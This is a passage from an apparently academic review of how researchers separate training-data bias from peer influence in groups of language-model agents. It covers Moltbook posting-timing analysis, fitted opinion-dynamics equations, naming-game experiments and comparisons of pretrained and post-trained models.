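Outside the laboratory, people may also be steering the agents while they interact. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, lets only AI agents post, but each agent has a human owner who can tell it what to write. News reports treated posts about machine consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion as signs of what agents do without human direction.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses timing to distinguish autonomous posts from human-influenced ones. The software that runs the agents wakes them on a schedule, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, whereas people can send instructions at any time. For each account, the study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give a value well above 1. The study counts accounts below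 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

This measure covered only the 18% of accounts that had posted at least five times. It classified 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as in between. None of six widely reported phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account, and three, including the religion and the talk of consciousness, began with irregular ones.

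Irregular timing is indirect evidence of human influence, however, and the study had no posts of known origin to check it against. The study's content-based signs of human influence were unrelated to timing. An owner could schedule posts at regular intervals, and an agent that posts regularly still follows a personality file that its owner may have written.

The study checks its method mainly against a shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents. It reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. Elsewhere, it attributes a rise in autonomous accounts to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. It cites both as support for the method, but the explanations conflict. The dates it gives for the shutdown also span about 68 hours, not the 44 it states.

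The study classified hostility towards humans as probably human-driven because such posts became seven times rarer after the restart, but a passing fashion among the agents could have faded just as quickly. Posts about "my human" became four times rarer, and the study traces that phrase to a file of suggested topics that the platform gave every agent. Readers could easily have mistaken the phrase for a convention that the agents had developed themselves.

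*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that private instructions could produce any post an agent might write unprompted, so a single post cannot show whether the agent was instructed. A partial exception is a post that reacts to a news event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction. Patterns across many accounts can also provide evidence, even when the origin of each post remains uncertain.

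Interaction seems to have changed Moltbook's agents little. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found only modest drift in what agents wrote about, and agents that responded to each other did not become more alike. Yet *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that about 185,000 agents showed many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as very unequal activity and attention that fades as posts age. Learned habits, the forum's design and the owners' instructions could all contribute to these patterns. Separating these possible causes would take an experiment in which researchers know, and preferably control, which agents receive live instructions.

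## Statistical models that divide bias from influence

Researchers can also estimate bias and influence from the same conversations, without removing partners or replacing messages. They record many exchanges and fit an equation that predicts how far an agent's opinion moves, with one term for the agent's own bias and another for its partner's influence. In its simplest form:

$$\text{shift} = \alpha\,(\text{partner's opinion} - \text{own opinion}) + \beta\,(\text{preferred opinion} - \text{own opinion})$$

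Suppose an agent's opinion is 0 on a scale from −2 to +2, and its model is biased toward an opinion of 1. The agent moves up by 0.7 when its partner is at +2 and down by 0.1 when its partner is at −2. The first observation gives 2α + β = 0.7 and the second gives −2α + β = −0.1, so α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. In real conversations, the opinion the model is biased toward is also unknown and every shift includes some random variation, so researchers look for the values that best fit many exchanges.

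### Two agents and twelve topics

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) fitted an extended version of this equation to conversations between two copies of a model. It used six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, and DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral fine-tuned to undo some of its post-training. The twelve topics ranged from vaccination and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi.

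Each agent started with one of five opinions, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). To instil it, the researchers had the model write a short monologue from that point of view and put it in the agent's prompt. The agents then exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both agents how far they agreed with a statement on the topic, and averaged the five possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They kept these questions out of the agents' memory so that measuring an opinion did not affect the conversation.

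The equation for the expected shift in agent *i*'s opinion has four terms:

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta_{\text{topic}}\,(b - x_i) + \beta_{\text{agree}}\,(2 - x_i) + \beta_{\text{anchor}}\,(x_1(0) - x_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the agent's current opinion and *x*ⱼ is its partner's. The interaction term moves the agent's opinion a fraction α of the way towards its partner's. Topic bias pulls it towards *b*, the opinion the model tends towards on the topic whatever its agents' starting opinions. Agreement bias pulls it towards +2, whatever the statement is. The anchoring term applies only to the second speaker and pulls its opinion towards the first speaker's opening opinion. Each term is also multiplied by e^(−*t*/τ), with its own τ, so that its effect can fade over the rounds.

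To tell topic bias from agreement bias, the researchers asked about each statement and its negation. Suppose α = 0.2, β_topic = 0.3, β_agree = 0.1 and *b* = 1.5, with no anchoring. An agent rates "Climate change is an important issue to address" at −1, and its partner rates it at +1. The agent's first shift is 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.45. When the statement is negated, the opinions and *b* change sign, but agreement bias still pulls towards +2, so the shift is −0.4 − 0.75 + 0.1 = −1.05. Both shifts bring the agent closer to thinking that climate change is important, but the second is 0.4 smaller. Only the agreement bias term could cause this difference.

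Most of the movement happened in the first round or two. In all six models, topic bias alone explained more of the variation in shifts than any other single term. The fitted *b* was close to the scientific consensus where there was one, and closer to neutral on matters of taste. It also tended to match the opinion the model gave when asked without an assigned view. Agreement bias varied much more between models. It was about as strong as topic bias in Llama, negative in Qwen, and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. Anchoring estimates were negative for every model except DolphinMixtral, but anchoring alone predicted very little.

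Interaction usually had the second-largest estimated effect, but in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two more capable models, its effect tended to exceed that of topic bias. The effect sizes are relative to how much each model's opinions moved, and these two models' opinions moved the least, so the larger effect may not mean that their partners influenced them more. Suppose interaction typically moves one model by 0.3 when its shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6, and another by 0.12 when the standard deviation is 0.2. The second model has the larger relative effect (0.6 against 0.5), although its partners move it less than half as far. Brockers and colleagues therefore attribute the prominence of interaction in these models partly to their weak biases. The two models also differ from the others in how their developers trained and hosted them, so capability is only one possible explanation for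 the difference.

### Changing the bias by fine-tuning

If the topic term measures a leaning in the model's weights, changing the weights should change *b*. To test this, Brockers and colleagues started with about 30,000 Telegram messages on climate change, some far from the scientific consensus. GPT-4o-mini rated the messages on the five-point scale, and the researchers selected the 725 closest to each point. They fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral, one on each set, and estimated a separate *b* for each starting opinion.

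The estimates of *b* rose steadily with the opinion in the training messages. For agents that started at −2, *b* was negative only in the fine-tuned version, so in the other models even these agents were pulled towards the consensus. These results are better evidence for the topic term than its match with the models' solo opinions, because the researchers changed the training and the estimates changed with it.

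Estimated interaction also tended to be larger after fine-tuning, which is harder to interpret. The agents may have responded more because their partners now held on to opposing views, or because training on argumentative messages changed how they respond to arguments. The researchers warn that fine-tuned agents "blur the line between interaction effects and training-set artifacts". An agent that moves towards a partner fine-tuned on Telegram messages is responding to the partner, but the partner's opinion comes from the training text.

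### Yes or no on a grid

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) fits a simpler equation to much larger groups. Identical agents occupy a square grid whose opposite edges are joined, so each has four neighbours. Each agent's state is either "yes" or "no". A program picks an agent at random, tells it its neighbours' states and asks which state it would like.

If *k* is the number of neighbours at "yes" minus the number at "no", the equation, a version of the one that Okawa took from the physics of magnets, is:

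$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2(h + Jk)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "yes", which is zero when both answers are equally likely. The bias *h* shifts the log-odds regardless of the neighbours' states, and *J* is the influence of each neighbour. The table compares two invented agents, one with a strong bias and weak influence from its neighbours, and one with the reverse.

| Neighbours at "yes" | *k* | Chance of "yes" if *h* = 1, *J* = 0.1 | Chance of "yes" if *h* = 0.1, *J* = 0.5 |
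|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 94% | 99% |
| 3 | 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 55% |
| 1 | −2 | 83% | 14% |
| 0 | −4 | 77% | 2% |

The agent with the strong bias says "yes" 94% of the time when all its neighbours do, and 77% of the time when none of them do. In a large group of such agents, about 94% would end up saying "yes", compared with 88% if they ignored their neighbours. Influence would therefore add about six percentage points, though someone who saw only the final grid might think the agents had reached a consensus by influencing each other.

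De Nobili estimated both numbers for three small open-weight models at a range of temperatures.

| Model | Bias *h* | Influence *J* of each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 2.8 at the lowest temperature | About 0.35 at the lowest temperature |
| Phi-4-mini | About 2.7 at first, falling to near zero by a temperature of 0.3 | About zero throughout |
| Mistral 7B | About 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4, and still substantial at the highest | Roughly 0.1 to 0.2, with large uncertainty |

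De Nobili concludes that these groups agree mostly because every agent has the same preference, and the estimates support this. With Llama's values at the lowest temperature, an agent surrounded by four neighbours at "no" would still say "yes" 94% of the time. De Nobili's comparison of *h* with *J* makes Llama's bias eight times as strong as its influence, but this understates the influence because *J* is the effect of a single neighbour. Four neighbours who agree contribute 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, so the bias is twice as strong as their combined influence.

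The prompt also gave agents no reason to coordinate, since it offered no reward for matching and asked no question that "yes" could answer. A low *J* therefore shows only that these models do not copy their neighbours by default with this prompt. They might still respond to them in a debate or a naming game, and De Nobili reports that other prompts dramatically changed the balance in preliminary tests.

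The agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* also had no incentive to agree. For most combinations of model and opinion pair, though, they followed the majority strongly enough to keep a group at the opinion they were biased against.

A strong bias also makes influence hard to measure. In the invented group where 94% of agents are at "yes", an agent would have four neighbours at "no" only about once in 60,000 updates if the neighbours' states were independent. Yet these rare cases show most clearly whether neighbours matter. De Nobili had this problem with Mistral and combined data from similar temperatures to get a stable estimate. Since the agents have no memory, it would be more direct to show the model every possible set of neighbours many times than to wait for them to occur in a group.

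To check the labels, De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in half the runs. In those runs, Llama and Phi-4-mini groups produced approximate mirror images of their original results, which confirms that they were following the word. Nearly all Mistral agents aligned in the original runs, but only about three-quarters did in the swapped ones. De Nobili attributes this to Mistral's strong preference for one label. But a complete swap should produce a mirror image however strong that preference is, so another feature of the set-up, such as word order or the starting states, may have contributed.

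### What else could produce the same numbers

An equation can fit well even when it describes the wrong process, since different mechanisms can produce similar trajectories, as Brockers and colleagues acknowledge. One-sided persuasion may be one such mechanism. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) found that debating agents reached agreement this way because they more readily accepted opinions that were more favourable to the statement under discussion.

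In an extreme version of this rule, agents move 40% of the way towards a partner who is more favourable than they are, and never towards a less favourable one. If researchers try every combination of starting opinions of −1 and +1, and fit only the interaction and agreement terms, the best fit is α ≈ 0.16 and β_agree ≈ 0.09. These agents move only when a partner persuades them, yet the fitted β_agree looks like a bias that would act without a partner.

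The equations also assume that the terms are additive and that influence always works in the same direction. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found exceptions when they tested seven open-weight models on three text-classification tasks. An agent classified a text, saw a peer's opposing answer and explanation, and then decided again. The researchers repeated each step ten times to measure the change in the agent's probabilities. Agents usually moved towards the peer, but on average 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, made them more confident in their original answer. For some pairs of models, the figure exceeded 40%. An equation with a single α would average the two reactions. If an agent moved towards its peer on half the questions and equally far away on the other half, the estimate would be zero, although the peer affected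 every answer.

A model with a strong preference can still be strongly influenced by its peers. When Laustsen and colleagues asked Gemma 27B to detect sarcasm, it gave the same answer all ten times for 99.95% of texts. Yet its average susceptibility to peers on this task was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift.

Copies of one model also share errors, which can look like influence. Suppose two copies separately answer a set of yes-or-no questions twice. Each gives the model's considered answer 80% of the time at first, and always the second time. The considered answer is "yes" for half the questions. A copy that first said "no" will switch to "yes" in 50% of the cases where the other copy first said "yes", but in 6% of the cases where the other copy also first said "no". A researcher who fitted an equation to these answers would wrongly infer strong influence between copies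 that never communicated. The other copy's first answer predicts the switch because it is evidence of the considered answer that both copies share.

A condition without peers, like the one Hao and colleagues used, can expose this error. Brockers and colleagues reduced the problem by assigning starting opinions in every combination, which kept a partner's first-round opinion from being a clue of this kind. It can become one in later rounds, because by then the partner has moved in a direction that depends on the model. The problem does not arise for De Nobili's agents, which have no memory and are shown only their neighbours' states.

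Even a sound estimate may not apply to the same model on another topic. Probine and colleagues fitted an equation to networks of 30 agents, with separate weights for an agent's current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its assigned opinion and a fixed bias. In Gemma networks, the weight on neighbours' opinions was 0.165 for gun control but 0.016 for vaccines. They caution that the bias term may combine the model's prior with effects of the prompt, post-training, the language typical of a topic and the way they measured opinions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) also reports that estimates of agents' influence and stubbornness depend on the question the agents are discussing.

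Influence also depends on who the partner is. In the experiment by Laustsen and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible to others. Yang's measurements of pairs and groups showed that an estimate from pairs may not apply to groups. An estimate of α or *J* therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, task and set of partners.

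### Recovering known values

Researchers can check a fitting procedure by testing it on data with known answers. They choose values for α and the other parameters, generate artificial conversations from the equation, and see whether the procedure recovers those values. Brockers and colleagues did this for several combinations of effects. Their procedure recovered the values, and it estimated a strength near zero for effects they had left out.

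*Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025), a study of a standard model of opinion change, distinguishes two reasons such a test can fail. Two sets of values may predict the same data, so no amount of data could separate them. Or their predictions may differ too little for a limited, noisy sample to show it. Both can happen with the equation at the start of this section. If the partner always holds the opinion that the model prefers, the two terms contain the same distance and only the sum α + β affects the result. Real conversations approach this case as they converge on the preferred opinion, so the later rounds contain little information about how to divide the shift between bias and influence.

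Success in a recovery test shows that the procedure would work if the agents followed the equation, but not that they do follow it. A plausible pattern in the estimates is not enough to validate them either. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) recovered the parameters of a model of student learning and forgetting exactly from artificial data designed for the purpose, but recovery failed on observational data. Even so, the faulty estimates of the forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the measured difficulty of the topics.

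### Predicting new runs

Researchers can also fit the equation to some runs and use it to predict others. This guards against overfitting, in which an equation with many adjustable numbers matches chance features of the data. Pokharel and Dantu used this test in their study of agents diagnosing diseases. Their equation has the same two terms as the simple one above, but they proposed that each agent has its own preferred opinion, or anchor, which researchers have to infer from its answers.

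The researchers ran three models on ten diseases, three times each, and compared the hidden-anchor equation with simpler ones, including one that used the agent's own first answer as the anchor. They fitted each equation to two runs for a disease and predicted the changes in the third. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average change, and negative for worse ones.

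| Model | First-answer anchor, same runs | Hidden anchor, same runs | First-answer anchor, unseen runs | Hidden anchor, unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor seemed to improve the equation greatly for every model on the runs used for fitting. On unseen runs, it clearly helped only for Llama, and it made the predictions for gpt-oss much worse. The average estimated strength of the anchor's pull was almost the same for all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, so a researcher who looked only at that estimate would have concluded that a hidden belief was equally important in all three.

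The anchors are also hard to estimate. Each anchor appears in the equation multiplied by its strength, so researchers have to divide by the estimated strength to find it. If the product is 0.06, a strength of 0.1 puts the anchor at a probability of 0.6, and a strength of 0.2 puts it at 0.3. In single runs, the uncertainty range for an agent's anchor strength included zero in 46% of cases for Llama and 87% for gpt-oss. The unseen runs were also repeats of diseases already used for fitting, so Llama's result shows that something pulls its agents in a repeatable direction on a given case. Pokharel and Dantu did not look inside the model for a belief corresponding to the anchor, and they call the idea that the anchor is a belief an interpretation.

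Equations can predict well and still divide bias from influence incorrectly. When a partner's opinion is close to the model's preferred opinion, many ways of dividing the same total predict equally well. In the study by Probine and colleagues, equations with no influence between agents predicted unseen runs best on some measures for several combinations of model and topic, even though the fuller equations gave neighbours some weight.

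A harder test is to predict what happens when bias and influence pull in opposite directions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* estimated both from individual choices, then started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the bias opposed. Across 20 random opinion pairs for each of nine models, the estimates correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would return to the favoured opinion. Mistaking bias for influence would have led to the wrong prediction for these groups, because influence held agents to the starting opinion while bias pulled them away from it. The estimates also predicted approximately how many agents with fixed opinions were needed to switch a group from one opinion to the other.

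## Comparing models that were trained differently

Many group experiments use several models, so another way to try to separate training from interaction is to run the same interaction with each model and compare the results. But it isn't safe to conclude that results that vary between models come from training, or that results that stay the same come from the interaction that all the runs had in common.

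### When different models give the same result

A striking common result comes from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, is the study mentioned earlier in which each agent sees a list of everyone else's choices. The two options were arbitrary, and nothing in the prompt told agents to agree. Models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families responded with the same kind of curve that Okawa used, but without the lean:

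$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here *P* is the probability of choosing the first option, *m* is again that option's lead over the other, and *β* is how strongly the agent follows the majority. The curve fitted nine of the ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned somewhat toward the minority option when the majority was small.

The curve describes how one agent answers one list, so it belongs to each model's conditional policy. An experimenter could measure it with lists that no group ever produced, so it is not a law of interaction to which training adds *β*. Its shape is also less surprising than it looks. The researchers randomly swapped the names of the options to cancel any preference for a letter, which makes the curve symmetrical around an even split. Any model that follows large majorities more reliably than small ones will then produce a rough S-shape.

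The models may all follow majorities because they learned to do so from similar text. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* provides evidence that models acquire similar biases from similar training. The biases it estimated for nine models were mostly positively correlated, most strongly between models from the same family, which it attributes to overlapping training text and similar aims in post-training.

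Testing more models therefore adds less evidence than their number suggests. If the biases of *n* models all correlate with each other at *ρ*, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With nine models and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 9/5, or fewer than two.

### When different models give different results

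In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents agreed in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. The rules were the same, so the cause must lie in the models. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of how differently the models respond. According to the preprint, a group of *N* agents agrees quickly only if *β*, the strength of each agent's tendency to follow the majority, exceeds about ½ ln *N*, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents. When 60% of the others support an option, a model with *β* = 1.8 chooses it 67% of the time and a model with *β* = 2.2 chooses it 71% of the time, yet the theory predicts quick agreement only for the second.

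Models differ in training text, size, design and post-training all at once, so a difference in their behavior also has many possible sources. De Marzo and colleagues found that the largest group of agents able to agree grows rapidly with the model's capabilities. In the preprint, the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. More capable models tend to be newer and to have had different post-training, so the trend could be explained by capability, age or post-training.

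Models in the same family differ in fewer ways than models from different families. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the larger model in each of three families tended to follow the majority more strongly, but the effect was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. Models in the same family can still behave very differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports cooperation rates of 0% for Qwen3-4B and 100% for Qwen3-8B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points, nearly to Qwen3-4B's level.

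Such differences don't always follow model size. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran a naming game with ten agents and ten meaningless labels. When agents remembered past rounds, groups of 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models all reached agreement at some point in each of 18 runs. The 7B and 32B groups still agreed in the last round of every run, but the 14B groups did so in only six.

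A difference between models may also appear under only one wording of the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, Phi-3 groups formed a convention in 90% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B groups never did. When the agents' character descriptions appeared as a table instead of a sentence, neither model's groups formed a convention. With a self-interested character, Llama groups formed a convention every time.

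These problems matter for the dispute over the original naming-game experiment. In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, Flint Ashery and colleagues note that the strength and direction of collective bias depend on the model. They treat this as evidence that the bias is hard to explain by data leakage or fixed biases in the training data alone. But models trained on different text should also behave differently if agents simply act out habits from that text.

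The argument counts against one kind of data origin, in which every model recalls the same published outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that populations of two models favour different letters 10% of the time if both recall one outcome, and 50% of the time if each follows its own learned habits. Observing a difference then favours habits over recall by five to one. But the difference doesn't help separate learned habits from interaction, because interaction between agents with different habits would also produce different winners, as it did for "her" and "his".

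### Before and after post-training

A cleaner comparison is between a pretrained model and its own post-trained version, which have the same architecture, size and pretraining text. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared single models in this way, rather than groups, to study cognitive biases. They asked each question once neutrally and once with an element that tends to bias people, then converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model showed the expected human bias.

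| Bias | OLMo-7B, pretrained | OLMo-7B, post-trained | T5-11B, pretrained | T5-11B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgements of valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgements of invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The pretrained models show almost no bias, so post-training seems to have created it. However, a pretrained model that answers erratically will also score near zero, even if it has a tendency that would show once it learned to answer questions properly. The two models also differed in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison cannot explain why the first two biases moved in opposite directions in them.

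The group experiments by De Marzo and colleagues and by Saab and Abdallah used only post-trained models, so they don't allow this comparison. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) comes closer. It tests models in repeated reference games, in which one player describes an item and the other tries to identify it. People playing such games gradually settle on short descriptions, but none of the off-the-shelf models did. After further post-training designed to teach this behaviour, the models' messages became shorter and more stable as the game went on.

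The descriptions formed during the exchanges, but only in models that had learned to form them. Someone who saw only the final models might credit the conventions to interaction alone. The researchers deliberately trained the models to do this, so the result does not show that ordinary post-training teaches it.

The stored tables that Flint and colleagues used would allow a direct test in the naming game, because a pretrained model also gives scores for the permitted words. Researchers could fill in a table for the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model and simulate the same populations from each. If both versions were equally likely to adopt a partner's word after a mismatch, that habit would predate post-training. A difference could mean that post-training changed the habit, or only that the two versions processed the prompt differently, because a pretrained model may treat the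 instructions as a document to continue.

### Crossing the two stages

To find out which stage mattered more, Itzhak and colleagues trained each of the two pretrained models separately on each model's post-training data. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. The other, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights they added. They measured 32 biases in each of the 12 resulting models.

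If the biases came from pretraining, models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar scores. If they came from post-training, models trained on the same instructions should have similar scores. The table shows the average distance between models' sets of scores.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
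| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score measures how well models fit their own group compared with the other group, and its maximum is 1. Grouping the models by pretraining works better, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

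But "mainly" here refers to the larger of two modest effects. Models with different pretraining were only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and the figure for instruction data was 4%. Most of the distance between models remained even when they had the same pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect credited to pretraining may not come from the text. The experiment also didn't test post-training that uses ratings or rewards.

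For some biases, repeating the training with a different random seed changed the score from near zero to much higher. The average scores over three seeds correlated with those of the original post-trained models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so they account for about a quarter and a third of the variation in the original scores, respectively. Some of the mismatch probably arose because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

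These seeds varied only the post-training. A model's slight preference for M over Q might also depend on chance in pretraining, such as its random initial weights. Such a preference would come from training but not from the training text. To detect it, researchers would have to pretrain several models on the same text with different seeds.

Results for single models may not carry over to groups. If the very large population of invented agents from the section on solo testing starts from an even split, everyone ends on A when agents pick A 52% of the time after a mismatch, and on B when they pick A 48% of the time. Post-training that moved this rate from 52% to 48% would barely affect how similar the individual models looked, but it would reverse the convention. A group version of the crossed design would therefore have to measure which convention forms in each of the four combinations.

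### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much training they have had on a type of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied this with 56 pretrained models. With the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math problems.

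The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for mathematics. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. They also created a similar gap by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models on this material.

Practice with the format explained the gap better than memorised answers did. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage in the usual format, in which a model scores each possible answer separately. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats.

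The paper's title mentions emergence, but here the word concerns the scale of a single model and not the behaviour of a group. An ability is emergent in this sense if models perform at chance until their training computation passes some threshold, and then improve. The researchers describe accuracy *A* with an equation that can be written as:

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - \log C_0) + \theta N$$

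Here *r* is the accuracy expected by chance, *C* is the computation used in pretraining and *C*₀ is the threshold. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the gap between the two groups. After older models had practised on 64,000 examples, the threshold for MMLU fell from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of about 23. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%, so much of the apparent jump in ability had come from a lack of practice.

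This affects how to interpret the link between capability and group size, because the preprint measured capability mainly by MMLU scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and in the preprint's group task the model also picks one of two labelled options. Practice with such questions might therefore raise both the MMLU score and the tendency to follow the majority. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since other measures of capability gave similar results.

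Researchers could give every model the same practice before a group experiment. Practising on records of successful naming games would teach agents to coordinate, and every population might then agree for that reason. Records with random choices would teach the format without rewarding any strategy. Any differences between models that remained after such practice would be unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the format.

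### Mixing models in one group

Experiments with identical agents can't show whether agreement depends on the agents being identical, but mixing models can test this. Saab and Abdallah first showed that being identical was not enough for agreement, since none of their 45 single-model groups agreed in the last round when agents had no record of earlier rounds. They then combined models from several families and gave each agent a memory of three rounds. The table shows the results with random pairing, from three runs of each mixture.

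| Models in the group of ten | Runs that ever agreed | Runs that agreed throughout the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, 14B and 7B | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with two TinyLlama agents replacing two 7B agents | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with two Yi agents instead of the TinyLlama agents | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 14B, Yi and TinyLlama | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B, Yi and TinyLlama | 0 | 0 |

The groups with TinyLlama show that agents can reach lasting agreement without being identical or even from the same family. The failures with Yi are more surprising, because all-Yi groups still agreed in the last round of 17 out of 18 runs with memory. Models that coordinate well with copies of themselves may therefore coordinate badly with each other.

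The split between model families persisted despite frequent contact. In the mixture without the 14B model, Yi agents and the others saw each other's differing labels about a thousand times in each direction under each of three pairing rules. Yi agents adopted the others' label in at most 3% of cases, and the others adopted Yi's label in at most 5.7%. Under random pairing and two other rules, the group repeatedly ended with eight agents on "sol" and two on "vel", divided by model family.

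Yi and Qwen can be compatible, however. Agents in a mixture of Yi, TinyLlama and two 7B Qwen models agreed in the last round of 14 out of 18 runs when the program deliberately paired agents from groups with different preferences. Compatibility therefore depends on the particular models and on which agents are paired, and three runs per mixture are too few to support general claims about a model family. Okawa's mixed debating groups behaved more predictably, but those agents could all see each other's answers.

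A convention that persists when different models are mixed cannot depend on a quirk of one model's weights, but it may still depend on tendencies that all the models learned, since Qwen and TinyLlama were both trained on human text. If the convention fails when models are mixed, that suggests copies of one model agree partly because they respond to the same history in the same way.

### Which comparison tests which origin

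The four possible origins in the training data call for different comparisons.

| Possible origin | Models to compare | Result that would support this origin |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a published result | Models trained before and after its publication | The behaviour appears only in the later models |
| A general habit learned from human text | Models with the same design and post-training, pretrained on different human text | The behaviour changes with the pretraining text |
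| Post-training | One pretrained model and several post-trained versions of it | The behaviour appears or changes after post-training |
| Text written by an earlier model | Copies of one pretrained model, each fine-tuned on a different model's output | Each copy behaves like the model that wrote its training text |

Publication dates cannot show whether models are recalling that naming games end in agreement, because that literature is older than any large language model. The dates are more useful for recent findings. Meta released Llama 3.1 before Flint Ashery and colleagues reported the model's preference for M over Q, so it could not have learned the preference from their paper. Newer models may have been trained on the paper, which would make a repeat of the experiment with them harder to interpret. Later models also differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so removing the relevant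 papers from one model's training text would be a better controlled test.

The comparison for general habits is the most expensive, because researchers have to pretrain at least two models from scratch. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this design as too costly, so they had to use two existing models that differed in more than their training text.

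## Controlling the training text and inventing unfamiliar games

Researchers who compare finished models have to accept whatever text the developers trained them on. Barrie and Törnberg argue that data leakage appears to be "a fundamental and intractable issue" without strict control over that text. Few researchers have such control, but others can approximate it by choosing a game that the text probably doesn't contain, searching the text if a developer has published it, training a model on text they have selected, or using agents trained without any text.

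### Disguising a known game

The cheapest option is to give a familiar game new names. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this would work even with unusual Unicode characters as the options, because the model could still recognise the structure. In the naming game, the structure is the rule that turns two choices, *x* and *y*, into points:

$$u(x, y) = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } x = y \\ -50 & \text{if } x \neq y \end{cases}$$

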